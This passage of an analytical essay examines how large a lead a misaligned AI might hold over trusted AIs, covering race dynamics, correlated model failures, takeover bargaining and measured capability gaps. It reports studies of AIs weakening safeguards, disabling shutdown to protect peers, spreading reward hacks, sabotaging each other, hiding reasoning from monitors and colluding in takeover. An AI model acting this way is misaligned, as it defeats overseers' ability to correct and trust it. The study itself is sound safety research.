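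### What shortens and lengthens a lead

Rivals can learn a great deal without doing the research themselves. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and by the end of March 2025 a reasoning model from Google DeepMind had the highest score on Epoch AI's index. Published papers and departing employees spread such ideas. Rivals can also train a model on the answers of a better one (*distillation*), which only requires access to the better model. A thief who copies the leader's newest model can eliminate the entire lead in a day, though the lead may open up again if the thief can't build the next model.

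Kokotajlo notes that a company that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them loses revenue, and competitors that do sell theirs may overtake it. Safety measures can also slow the leader. After its model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on its newest models for two weeks.

But a leading company also has advantages that can help it stay ahead. It can attract investors and talented staff more easily, get more data from its customers, and use its greater computing power to run more experiments. It can lobby for regulations that keep competitors out, which Kokotajlo thinks big companies often do. It can also keep its methods private. When the evaluation organisation METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According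 to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

A misaligned AI could go further than a company would and sabotage its rivals, by breaking into their computers or by spoiling research when people ask it to help study trusted AIs. A mild precedent for AI agents undermining their supervisors appears in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which mentions that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AIs.

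However, a misaligned AI that escapes from its developer may lose most of these advantages. If it can't get enough computing power to train a better version of itself, it stays as capable as it was when it left, and a trusted AI that is four months behind catches up in four months. The misaligned AI's best chance of extending its lead may therefore be to stay and keep doing research for a company that trusts it.

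### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its coding agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human in its research organisation worked. But OpenAI didn't expect research to speed up by nearly as much. Work that agents can't do takes up a growing share of researchers' time, and computing power limits how many experiments they can run. Agents did very little high-level planning, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

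OpenAI published new figures in November. As EconoTimes reports, the share of tasks that agents completed without any human help had roughly doubled or better since March:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. Success also varied with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when they watched training runs for problems, but only 25% when they wrote the code that runs finished models for users.

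AIs seem to be taking over the work of coming up with ideas more slowly than routine work. The OpenAI researchers interviewed for the November report complained about their agents' judgement. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the researchers said that humans had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

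Epoch AI directly tested whether AIs could invent a new method for training AI (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours on a graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train AI. It then compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method or had access to the internet.

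Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by adapting older methods, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful. Both repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both described their work as more original and successful than it was. A company that relied on such researchers would have to check all their work, which would use up much of the time they saved.

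Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training, so they only had to reproduce its method. Astra did best, partially copying the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to copy it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original. Publishing a method therefore doesn't close a gap immediately, at least for a developer that relies on AIs like these to get the method working.

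This test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. The result still suggests that the process Forethought describes hasn't fully begun, because the models couldn't take over a whole research project.

AI can speed up research well before then. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic. METR's best estimate was that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, though different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

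If Anthropic had doubled its pace while a rival stayed at the old one, the rival would fall another month behind every month. This is probably not happening between Anthropic and OpenAI, since both use AI heavily in their research. If all the leading companies speed up together, the time between them may stay the same. A developer without comparable AIs to do research would still fall behind all of them.

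### Using the best model in private

A developer can use a new model for its own research before anyone else has access to it. In September 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's work on Codex, wrote that Astra had probably been the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI had moved some plans forward by six months.

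Sottiaux's claim was about some of OpenAI's plans, apparently for products. A plan can move to an earlier date because the original date was too cautious or because managers gave it more staff, so it doesn't follow that OpenAI's next model arrived six months sooner.

OpenAI's own records are consistent with Astra having changed how its researchers worked. The value of the AI they used each day rose steeply from late July, which Willison guesses is when they got access to the model. The median reached $2,400 a day in October. But these figures are based on list prices, so they also rise when researchers do the same work with a more expensive model.

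For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI's survey of its staff suggests that having agents at all has an effect of similar size. The median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep its coding agents. If they judged correctly, and if output is proportional to headcount, the agents let each person do the work of about 1.7 people.

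As a rough calculation, suppose the leader has each new model to itself for two months, while its rivals use a model as far behind as Opus 4.6 was behind Fable 5. If all the leader's research went 1.8 times as fast as its rivals' research, it would do 3.6 months' work in those two months and gain 1.6 months on them. With three new models a year, the lead would grow by nearly five months a year. But METR chose a task with a clear numerical score, which suits AI agents well, so other research may speed up less. If only half of the leader's research sped up, the lead would grow by less than two months a year. The leader might also lose about that much to leaks, published research and copying.

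Liberty asks whether a private lead compounds faster than it spreads to others. Rivals benefit when a company releases a model, but the company may already be using the next one. Within days of Sottiaux's comment, OpenAI announced that a model significantly more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, using about 10,000 agents at once.

Other leading developers may also have good unreleased models, which would keep the gaps between developers smaller than the calculation suggests. But private use of such models can still widen a misaligned AI's lead over defenders who can use only released models, even while the leading companies stay level with one another.

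## How many independent developers there are and whether their AIs fail together

A close race between leading companies helps defenders only if at least one of them has a trustworthy AI. If one company's AI is misaligned and the only rival with a trustworthy AI is nine months behind, the lead is nine months, even if other rivals are closer. If no rival's AI is trustworthy, defenders have only much weaker AIs, or none.

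### The chance that nobody has a trustworthy AI

Suppose each lineage has a 30% chance of being trustworthy and is otherwise misaligned. With a single lineage, there is a 70% chance that no trustworthy AI exists. With four lineages that succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If there is instead a 50% chance that all four succeed or fail together, and they are otherwise independent, the chance that all four fail is the average of 70% and 24%, or 47%.

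| Lineages | No trustworthy AI (independent) | No trustworthy AI (50% chance of one fate) | Some misaligned AI (independent) | Some misaligned AI (50% chance of one fate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 60% | 91% | 81% |
| 4 | 24% | 47% | 99% | 85% |
| 10 | 3% | 36% | almost 100% | 85% |

Four partly linked lineages therefore have about the same chance of total failure as two independent ones, and adding more partly linked lineages cannot bring that chance below 35%. Making the lineages more different can help as much as adding new ones. With four lineages, cutting the chance of a shared fate from 50% to 25% lowers the chance of total failure to 36%. Adding six more lineages instead would also lower it to 36%.

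More lineages also make it likelier that some misaligned AI exists. That is all that matters on the absolute view, if a single misaligned AI above the threshold is enough for a catastrophe. On the relative view, a world with both kinds of AI may be safe. Let *s* be the chance that people come through such a mixed world. One lineage gives them a 30% chance of safety, and four independent lineages give them about

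1% + 75% × *s*

so four lineages are safer than one if *s* is above about 39%. If *s* is 80%, for example, people have a 61% chance with four independent lineages and a 46% chance with four partly linked ones. A possible shared fate shrinks the benefit of having more lineages but doesn't change the 39% threshold, because four lineages with one fate are exactly as safe as a single lineage.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come to a similar conclusion from a more pessimistic assumption, that each superintelligence has only a 10% chance of being aligned. They would rather have a large population of superintelligences, a tenth of them aligned, than rely on a single one. They also argue that an AI with more rivals is less likely to attack, because it would have to defeat each rival before that rival could defend itself, and it couldn't be sure that none of them was ahead of it. They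 accept that people could become casualties of a long war between AIs. Their argument also depends on the aligned tenth being roughly as capable as the rest, which is doubtful if making an AI trustworthy takes time.

### The trustworthy AI may also be the late one

Kokotajlo expected the alignment tax to set a company back by more than three months. If so, trustworthy AIs will tend not to be close to the frontier. Suppose four companies are zero, one, two and three months behind the frontier, and making an AI trustworthy takes four months. If only the second-place company does this, the best trusted AI is five months behind the frontier instead of one. If only the leader does it, the leader falls three months behind the new frontrunner.

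Some safety measures put a company further behind the longer it uses them. A company that spends four months on extra tests and then returns to its old pace stays four months behind. But if it permanently accepts a less efficient design that makes its research 20% slower, it loses another month every five months. Elaris Labs accepts a less efficient design in the AI Futures Project's scenario by keeping its AI's reasoning readable.

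Kokotajlo didn't calculate his figure, and the tax could be smaller. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that competition can also reward safety, because customers may prefer safer systems and companies want to look more responsible than their rivals. Honest AIs might even speed up research. The models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method overstated their results, and a company whose AIs reported results accurately would spend less time checking them.

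### Similar methods, similar mistakes

Abram Demski doubted that adding companies would help much. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin, he argued that even if there were hundreds or thousands of leading companies instead of three to five, they would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. One company's AI can also start to act like another's if its training data includes the other's output. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise treats serious misalignment in any company's model as evidence about every company's models, because causes such as rewarding the wrong behaviour aren't specific to one company. It says developers should explain why they don't expect the same problem in their own models.

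Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even between models from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

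This agreement may arise partly because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the measured excess agreement depends heavily on how often one assumes independent models would agree. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for tempting answers by checking how often other models chose them. Their 38 models still shared more wrong answers than expected by chance. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing differed most in structure. They measured this difference by how much space a compression program saved by compressing two models' texts together. Defenders who want a second opinion might therefore do better to choose an AI that measurably differs from their own than to just buy one from another company.

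Shared mistakes in tests are only indirect evidence about misalignment, since two AIs could make the same chemistry mistakes when only one of them is misaligned. Shared blind spots can even help defenders, because if the misaligned AI and the trusted AI overlook the same plans, the misaligned AI has fewer plans that the defenders haven't foreseen. The danger is that several trusted AIs all overlook a plan that the misaligned AI finds.

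*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* provides more direct evidence of shared misbehaviour. In its tests of eight models from six developers, all eight took unrequested steps to protect another AI, such as disabling a shutdown process or copying a model's parameters to another server. A trusted AI with this tendency might be less likely to report a misaligned one. But a model can protect another AI in a staged test without having any wider plan, so the result doesn't mean that all eight would fail defenders in a real conflict.

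### Misbehaviour that spreads

AIs could also fail together because one picks up bad behaviour from another after training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could honestly report the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

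When they worked alone, 7% of the agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had marked as accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly all the cheats, 34% of the agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

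These experiments provide little evidence about separately trained lineages. Fourteen of the 17 used copies of a single OpenAI model, and none changed a model's parameters. The habit also faded quickly. A fresh agent given a new problem and only its predecessor's notes cheated 39% of the time if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it hadn't. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it was shown an accepted cheat.

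Other Claude models have done much worse. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small open-weight models to cheat on programming tests, then showed their code to models without this training. One of the small models had learned to add a file that made failed tests show up as passes. After seeing ten examples of its work, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 85% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. So cheating can spread between lineages through shared code. If a developer's model resists one test, defenders can't assume that the developer's models will resist the next.

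Ideas can spread in the same way. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, had one agent try to convince its teammates that AIs should dominate humans. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google took up the idea, but two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI didn't. Adding a short warning to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, so defenders can prevent this kind of shared failure with little effort, at least for now.

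A tendency can also pass from one model to another through training data that seems unrelated to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) steered a model into cheating at chess and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained another copy of the original model on those lists. The copy tried to cheat in 58% of its games, compared with 11% without this training. In earlier experiments, a fondness for owls passed only between models built on the same base. If misalignment behaves similarly, defenders have more reason to distrust an older model from the misaligned AI's lineage than a rival company's model.

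Even copies of one model don't always act together. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on mathematical conjectures. After one copy found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs, fake solutions to all the remaining problems spread within 27 minutes. But other copies examined the fakes, warned their peers and filed complaints, although no human had alerted them.

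None of these experiments can estimate the chance that all lineages turn out the same way, so the 50% in the calculation remains a guess. They do suggest keeping a trusted AI away from code and messages written by a suspect AI, unless the trusted AI is inspecting them. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) also recommends that the AI monitoring a group of agents come from a different model family.

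### If all the leading AIs are misaligned

Defenders might still survive without a trustworthy AI if the misaligned ones worked against one another. But Lukas Finnveden, in a comment under Kokotajlo's reply, expected several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate in overthrowing humanity and then "divide the spoils", even if different companies had developed them in entirely different ways.

Otto Barten, who founded the Existential Risk Observatory, expects AIs to check one another instead. He thinks their goals will be as varied as people's, so they will cooperate only where it suits them. In his example, if an AI running a company let its factories use up so much oxygen that people suffered, an AI journalist would have a strong story to report and an AI policymaker would write a rule against it. He argues that most AIs would resist a takeover because the existing order would suit them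 better than rule by another AI.

Barten's argument is most convincing for a world with many AIs in different jobs, none of them much more powerful than the others. It is weaker for three or four superintelligences that could all gain by splitting what people now own. They could cooperate even with different goals, if each preferred a share of the world to the risk of fighting over it.

Present-day AIs offer evidence for both sides. The models in the peer-preservation study protected other AIs without being asked. But Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents had to convert the same codebase into different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some even used self-replicating malware for sabotage.

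Some people hope to exploit such conflicts by arranging for each AI to gain from betraying the others and siding with humans. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against this plan. GideonF, another commenter under Kokotajlo's reply, thought an AI might well prefer a deal with people. If three AIs took over together, each might get a third of the resources in the reachable universe, whereas people could offer one of them 80% for help in defeating the other two.

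Thane Ruthenis objected that people couldn't verify or enforce such a deal, and that a superintelligence would betray them as soon as they were no longer useful. Ruthenis argued that if people asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would supply tools with hidden flaws, and that even a mathematical proof might rely on a bug in the proof-checking software or a predictable human misunderstanding.

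Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He argued that people can make credible promises through courts and laws they intend to preserve, while an AI that is lying and breaking the law to seize power gives other AIs little reason to trust it. He added that a single AI that sided with people could expose all the others. Finnveden replied that the AIs could arrange to keep some power over one another after a takeover, so they wouldn't have to rely on promises. He also thought people probably wouldn't offer AIs a large share of future resources, even to save themselves. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals and that people might not, but he pointed out that an AI with modest wants might settle for much less than a large share.

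Ruthenis was writing about people without enhanced abilities. A trusted AI nearly as capable as the AI offering a deal could check that AI's tools and proofs for hidden flaws, so a smaller lead would also make bargaining safer. Without such a trusted AI, people would probably do better to make deals early, with misaligned AIs that are still too weak to take over and less likely to get away with a betrayal.

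### One merged project or several

Governments could reduce the number of lineages by merging the leading companies' work into one project. Davidson opposed this in his exchange with Kokotajlo, because a merger could eliminate the only company with an aligned AI. He and Rose Hadshar had already examined the question in Forethought's paper. They concluded that a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, but they were very uncertain.

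The paper objects mainly to the power that a merged project would give a few people. Without competitors, fewer people outside the project would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing, such as training an AI to be secretly loyal to one leader. The project would also have less reason to sell its best models, so the rest of the world would have weaker AI. That would leave outside defenders further behind if the project's own AI turned out to be misaligned.

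The case for merging is that companies without Western competitors would have less reason to neglect safety. One project might also be easier to protect from thieves, particularly with a government's help. It could pool its computing power to build a longer lead over China, then use some of that lead to make its AI trustworthy. Forethought doubts that the lead would grow much, because China might merge its own projects and try harder to steal the models, and bureaucracy might slow the American project.

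In the earlier calculation, people have a 46% chance of safety with four partly linked lineages and an 80% chance of coming through a mixed world. To improve on that, a merger would have to raise the chance that its single lineage is trustworthy from 30% to more than 46%. If the chance of coming through a mixed world is only 50%, a chance above 34% would be enough. People who think attackers have a large advantage should therefore find merging more attractive, at least as protection against misaligned AI.

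As a compromise, a central project could do only the basic training and safety testing, then let private companies adapt its models and sell them. This would limit the project's power, but all the companies' AIs would share a base and might inherit the same fault. Forethought also suggests having several projects that need a central body's approval before they train a much more capable AI, which would keep the lineages separate. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers a project that several countries would run together.

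Kokotajlo also worries about building one dominant AI, but he wants countries to regulate the technology jointly, somewhat as the UN Security Council handles threats to peace. He believes attack is generally easier than defence with AI, but thinks joint regulation still has a reasonable chance of working. A commenter with a background in political science replied that the United States and China can both veto the Security Council's decisions, and doubted that a binding treaty was feasible without reform.

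Separate lineages could also survive inside a single government. Finnveden suggested that different companies' AIs could run different military units, so that no single AI controlled the whole army, though he still feared that the AIs might all be misaligned and collude. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would be safe even if all of one company's AIs were misaligned, but he expected that it wouldn't, because doing so would slow it down in its race with China and its leaders would already trust the leading company's AI.

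## How large the gaps are today

Nobody has measured the lead of a misaligned AI over trusted AIs, because nobody can reliably tell which of today's models are misaligned. Researchers have instead measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how far apart the leading developers are. There is also some evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones. These gaps are proxies for the lead, and the best proxy depends on which models the defenders can use. A hospital that has to keep its data on its own servers may rely on open-weight models, while a bank can pay for the best closed model on the market.

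### How the index works

Many of the published figures come from the ECI, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks. Models aren't all tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models tested on several. If most models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second is harder, and a model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the common scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

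The scores are estimates. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in September 2026, but Epoch AI's 90% range for it runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Scores also shift as new results come in. Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1, rose from 164 when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first topped the index to 166 in late October. A difference of one or two points therefore means little, particularly between scores published at different times.

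### Open-weight and closed models

In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it found an average gap of four months, or 8 points, though this average covers a period of only five months, compared with almost three years for the earlier one.

The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for when one model has caught up with another. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. It recalculated the models' scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

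For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5. K2.6 is probably the weaker model, but it counts as Gemini 3 Pro's equal if it scores higher in just one recalculation out of 20. If Epoch AI had required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average gap would have been six months. That is closer to what the index implies, since 8 points of progress take almost seven months at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The generous rule is therefore probably part of the reason four months and 8 points don't match.

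Both figures may also be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are not published. This may be because their developers train more heavily for the public ones. The gap can be measured as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each score. In 2026, it was roughly four to six months on nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on eight private ones. Some of the difference may arise because testers, to keep their questions secret, often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals.

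Gaps in hacking ability matter more to defenders than an average over every skill. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it.

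These comparisons show how long ago closed models were at the level open-weight models have now reached, but not how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. This difference mattered in July because two closed models from April, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

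Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 soon came close to Anthropic's Mythos. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similarly capable to Mythos had arrived, five months after Anthropic announced it. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's figures are broadly consistent with theirs. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of the ECI that covers only hacking, and found that GLM-5.3 scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, so the gap isn't limited to hacking.

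Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, which can make up for some of the lag. AISI calculated that on hacking tasks both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. Defenders with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with the DeepSeek model.

### The distance between leading developers

Epoch AI published scores for models released up to mid-August 2026. They show two developers almost level at the top and six others close together behind them:

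| Developer | Best released model | ECI score | Points behind | When the frontier passed that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | June 2026 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | March 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | March 2026 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | March 2026 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | February 2026 |
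| DeepSeek | V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 7.3 | February 2026 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | February 2026 |

The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the index can't show which is ahead. By the strict rule, the other six were five to six months behind in mid-August. Open-weight models aren't always further behind than closed ones. Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot had promised to publish, was ahead of everything that Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had released.

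A developer's place in the table also depends on when it last released a large model. Google DeepMind held the record in November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, but its August entry is from Flash, its series of smaller models. In October it released Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called that score the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. Google DeepMind's research may have been nearer to the frontier all summer than its products.

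The gap can also reopen suddenly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 by 11 November. Epoch AI's trend, fitted to models released before Astra, predicted 168 for that date and didn't reach 174 until about April 2027. An open-weight model would now need a score of about 166 to bring the gap back to the 8 points it was in May, and Kimi K3 was almost 9 points short of that score in July.

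OpenAI responded within weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it and Fable 5.2 are the top two models on the ECI. The same two lead a separate index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, at about 62 points, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Carbon third, at 60. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out only a few months earlier, so its 2-point lead over Gemini 4 Carbon represents perhaps a month of progress.

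Which developer leads depends on the skill. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general ECI and set a record of 170 on the mathematics version. But it trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points on software engineering, as Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Defenders whose AI is second overall may therefore be ahead in the skill they most need, or much further behind in it than the overall gap suggests.

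### What a few points can mean

AIs with similar scores on an index can still differ greatly in practice. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could turn known software flaws into working attacks. The 898 flaws came from ordinary programs, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, an agent got the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent then had two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a hidden password-like string. Another AI checked that the agent had used the intended flaw and not an easier one.

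The results from May 2026 look very different from the same models' scores on the ECI:

| Model | ECI score | Working attacks, out of 898 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | none published | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 156.5 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 150.9 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after GPT-5.4 and scored only 2 points higher on the ECI, but it produced more than twice as many attacks. It scored 8 points higher than GLM-5.1, an open-weight model released in the same month, and produced 30 times as many attacks. Epoch AI measured the same average gap of 8 points between open-weight and closed models that spring.

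A likely reason is that such an attack has many steps that all have to work. If it takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will complete about 11% of its attacks, and a model that gets each one right 90% of the time will complete about 35%. A modest improvement at every step therefore triples the number of successes. Small improvements at each step could likewise make a takeover plan with many steps much more likely to succeed.

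These ratios reflect more than ability. The models ran in different agent programs, mostly built by their own developers, and some gave up early. Claude Opus 4.7 spent an average of 14 minutes on each flaw, while GPT-5.4 spent 104. The main test also switched off standard protections that real systems use. When Wang and colleagues switched them on, many of the successes disappeared, but not all. Mythos had the overall lead, but it broke into the core of Linux only 12 times, compared with 22 for GPT-5.5.

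Mythos was still an unusually large step. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, though its practical advantage at finding them was less clear. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, while defenders who had planned on the trend would have expected a model like it around November. By September, anybody could already download GLM-5.3.

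### Unreleased models

Most defenders also couldn't use Mythos at first, because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI now have more capable models that no outsider can use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at the two companies. The sources described the unreleased models as "far more powerful" than anything the companies had released, and said the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

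The sources gave no scores, and people alarmed by a model may overstate what it can do. But some of the models' achievements are public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results on hundreds of other mathematical problems. An unreleased model also broke into Hugging Face.

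These achievements are hard to convert into months or points. Nobody has published a test in which a released model attempted the Riemann hypothesis with the same computing power and expert help, so part of the difference may come from how the companies used their models. The new models may also be unusually far ahead in mathematics. Outsiders can't test the new models to settle either question, and they learn only what the companies choose to announce.

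Even AI companies may not know how capable their models are. According to Mills, researchers say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. A model that deliberately did badly on a test would make the gap look smaller than it is.

Past delays in releasing models give a rough idea of how large the gaps are. Buck notes in *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, that OpenAI finished the main stage of training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for ten months. Anthropic published test results for Mythos one month after it began using the model internally. At the recent rate of progress, ECI scores rise by about 1 point in one month and about 12 points in ten months. But OpenAI spent some of the seven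 months on further training and testing of GPT-4, so it had the finished model to itself for less time than that.

Buck guessed that the private information available inside a leading company was worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. He expected this advantage to shrink at first, as competition forced companies to release models sooner, but to grow once a company was far enough ahead to stop worrying about its rivals. According to Mills, the advantage could also grow if companies kept future frontier models for internal use only, which people inside them are debating because they don't know how to make the models safe to release. Outside defenders might then never get those models, even as the models improved.

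For outside defenders, the release lag adds to any other gap. Suppose an unreleased misaligned model is three months ahead of the best released model. Defenders who use the best released model are three months behind it. Those who use the best open-weight model, which is six to seven months behind released models at hacking, are nine to ten months behind. The developer's own defenders may have no release lag, but only if they have an unreleased model they can trust.

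Published figures are therefore likely to understate the lead that outside defenders would face. They compare models with the best *public* model, and even that comparison is incomplete. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public test results, so its record of the frontier from April to June 2026 leaves out Mythos and shows GPT-5.5 Pro in front. Some benchmarks have also become too easy to show how far ahead the leader is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on some of the hardest mathematics problems used as a benchmark and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, so a much better model could score hardly any higher on either.

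The gap in research ability may be larger still. Open-weight models probably owe some of their ability to distillation from closed ones, so, as Buck points out, the gap between the finished models understates how far behind the open-weight developers' own methods are. If closed developers stopped releasing their best models, open-weight developers would have nothing new to distill and might quickly fall further behind.

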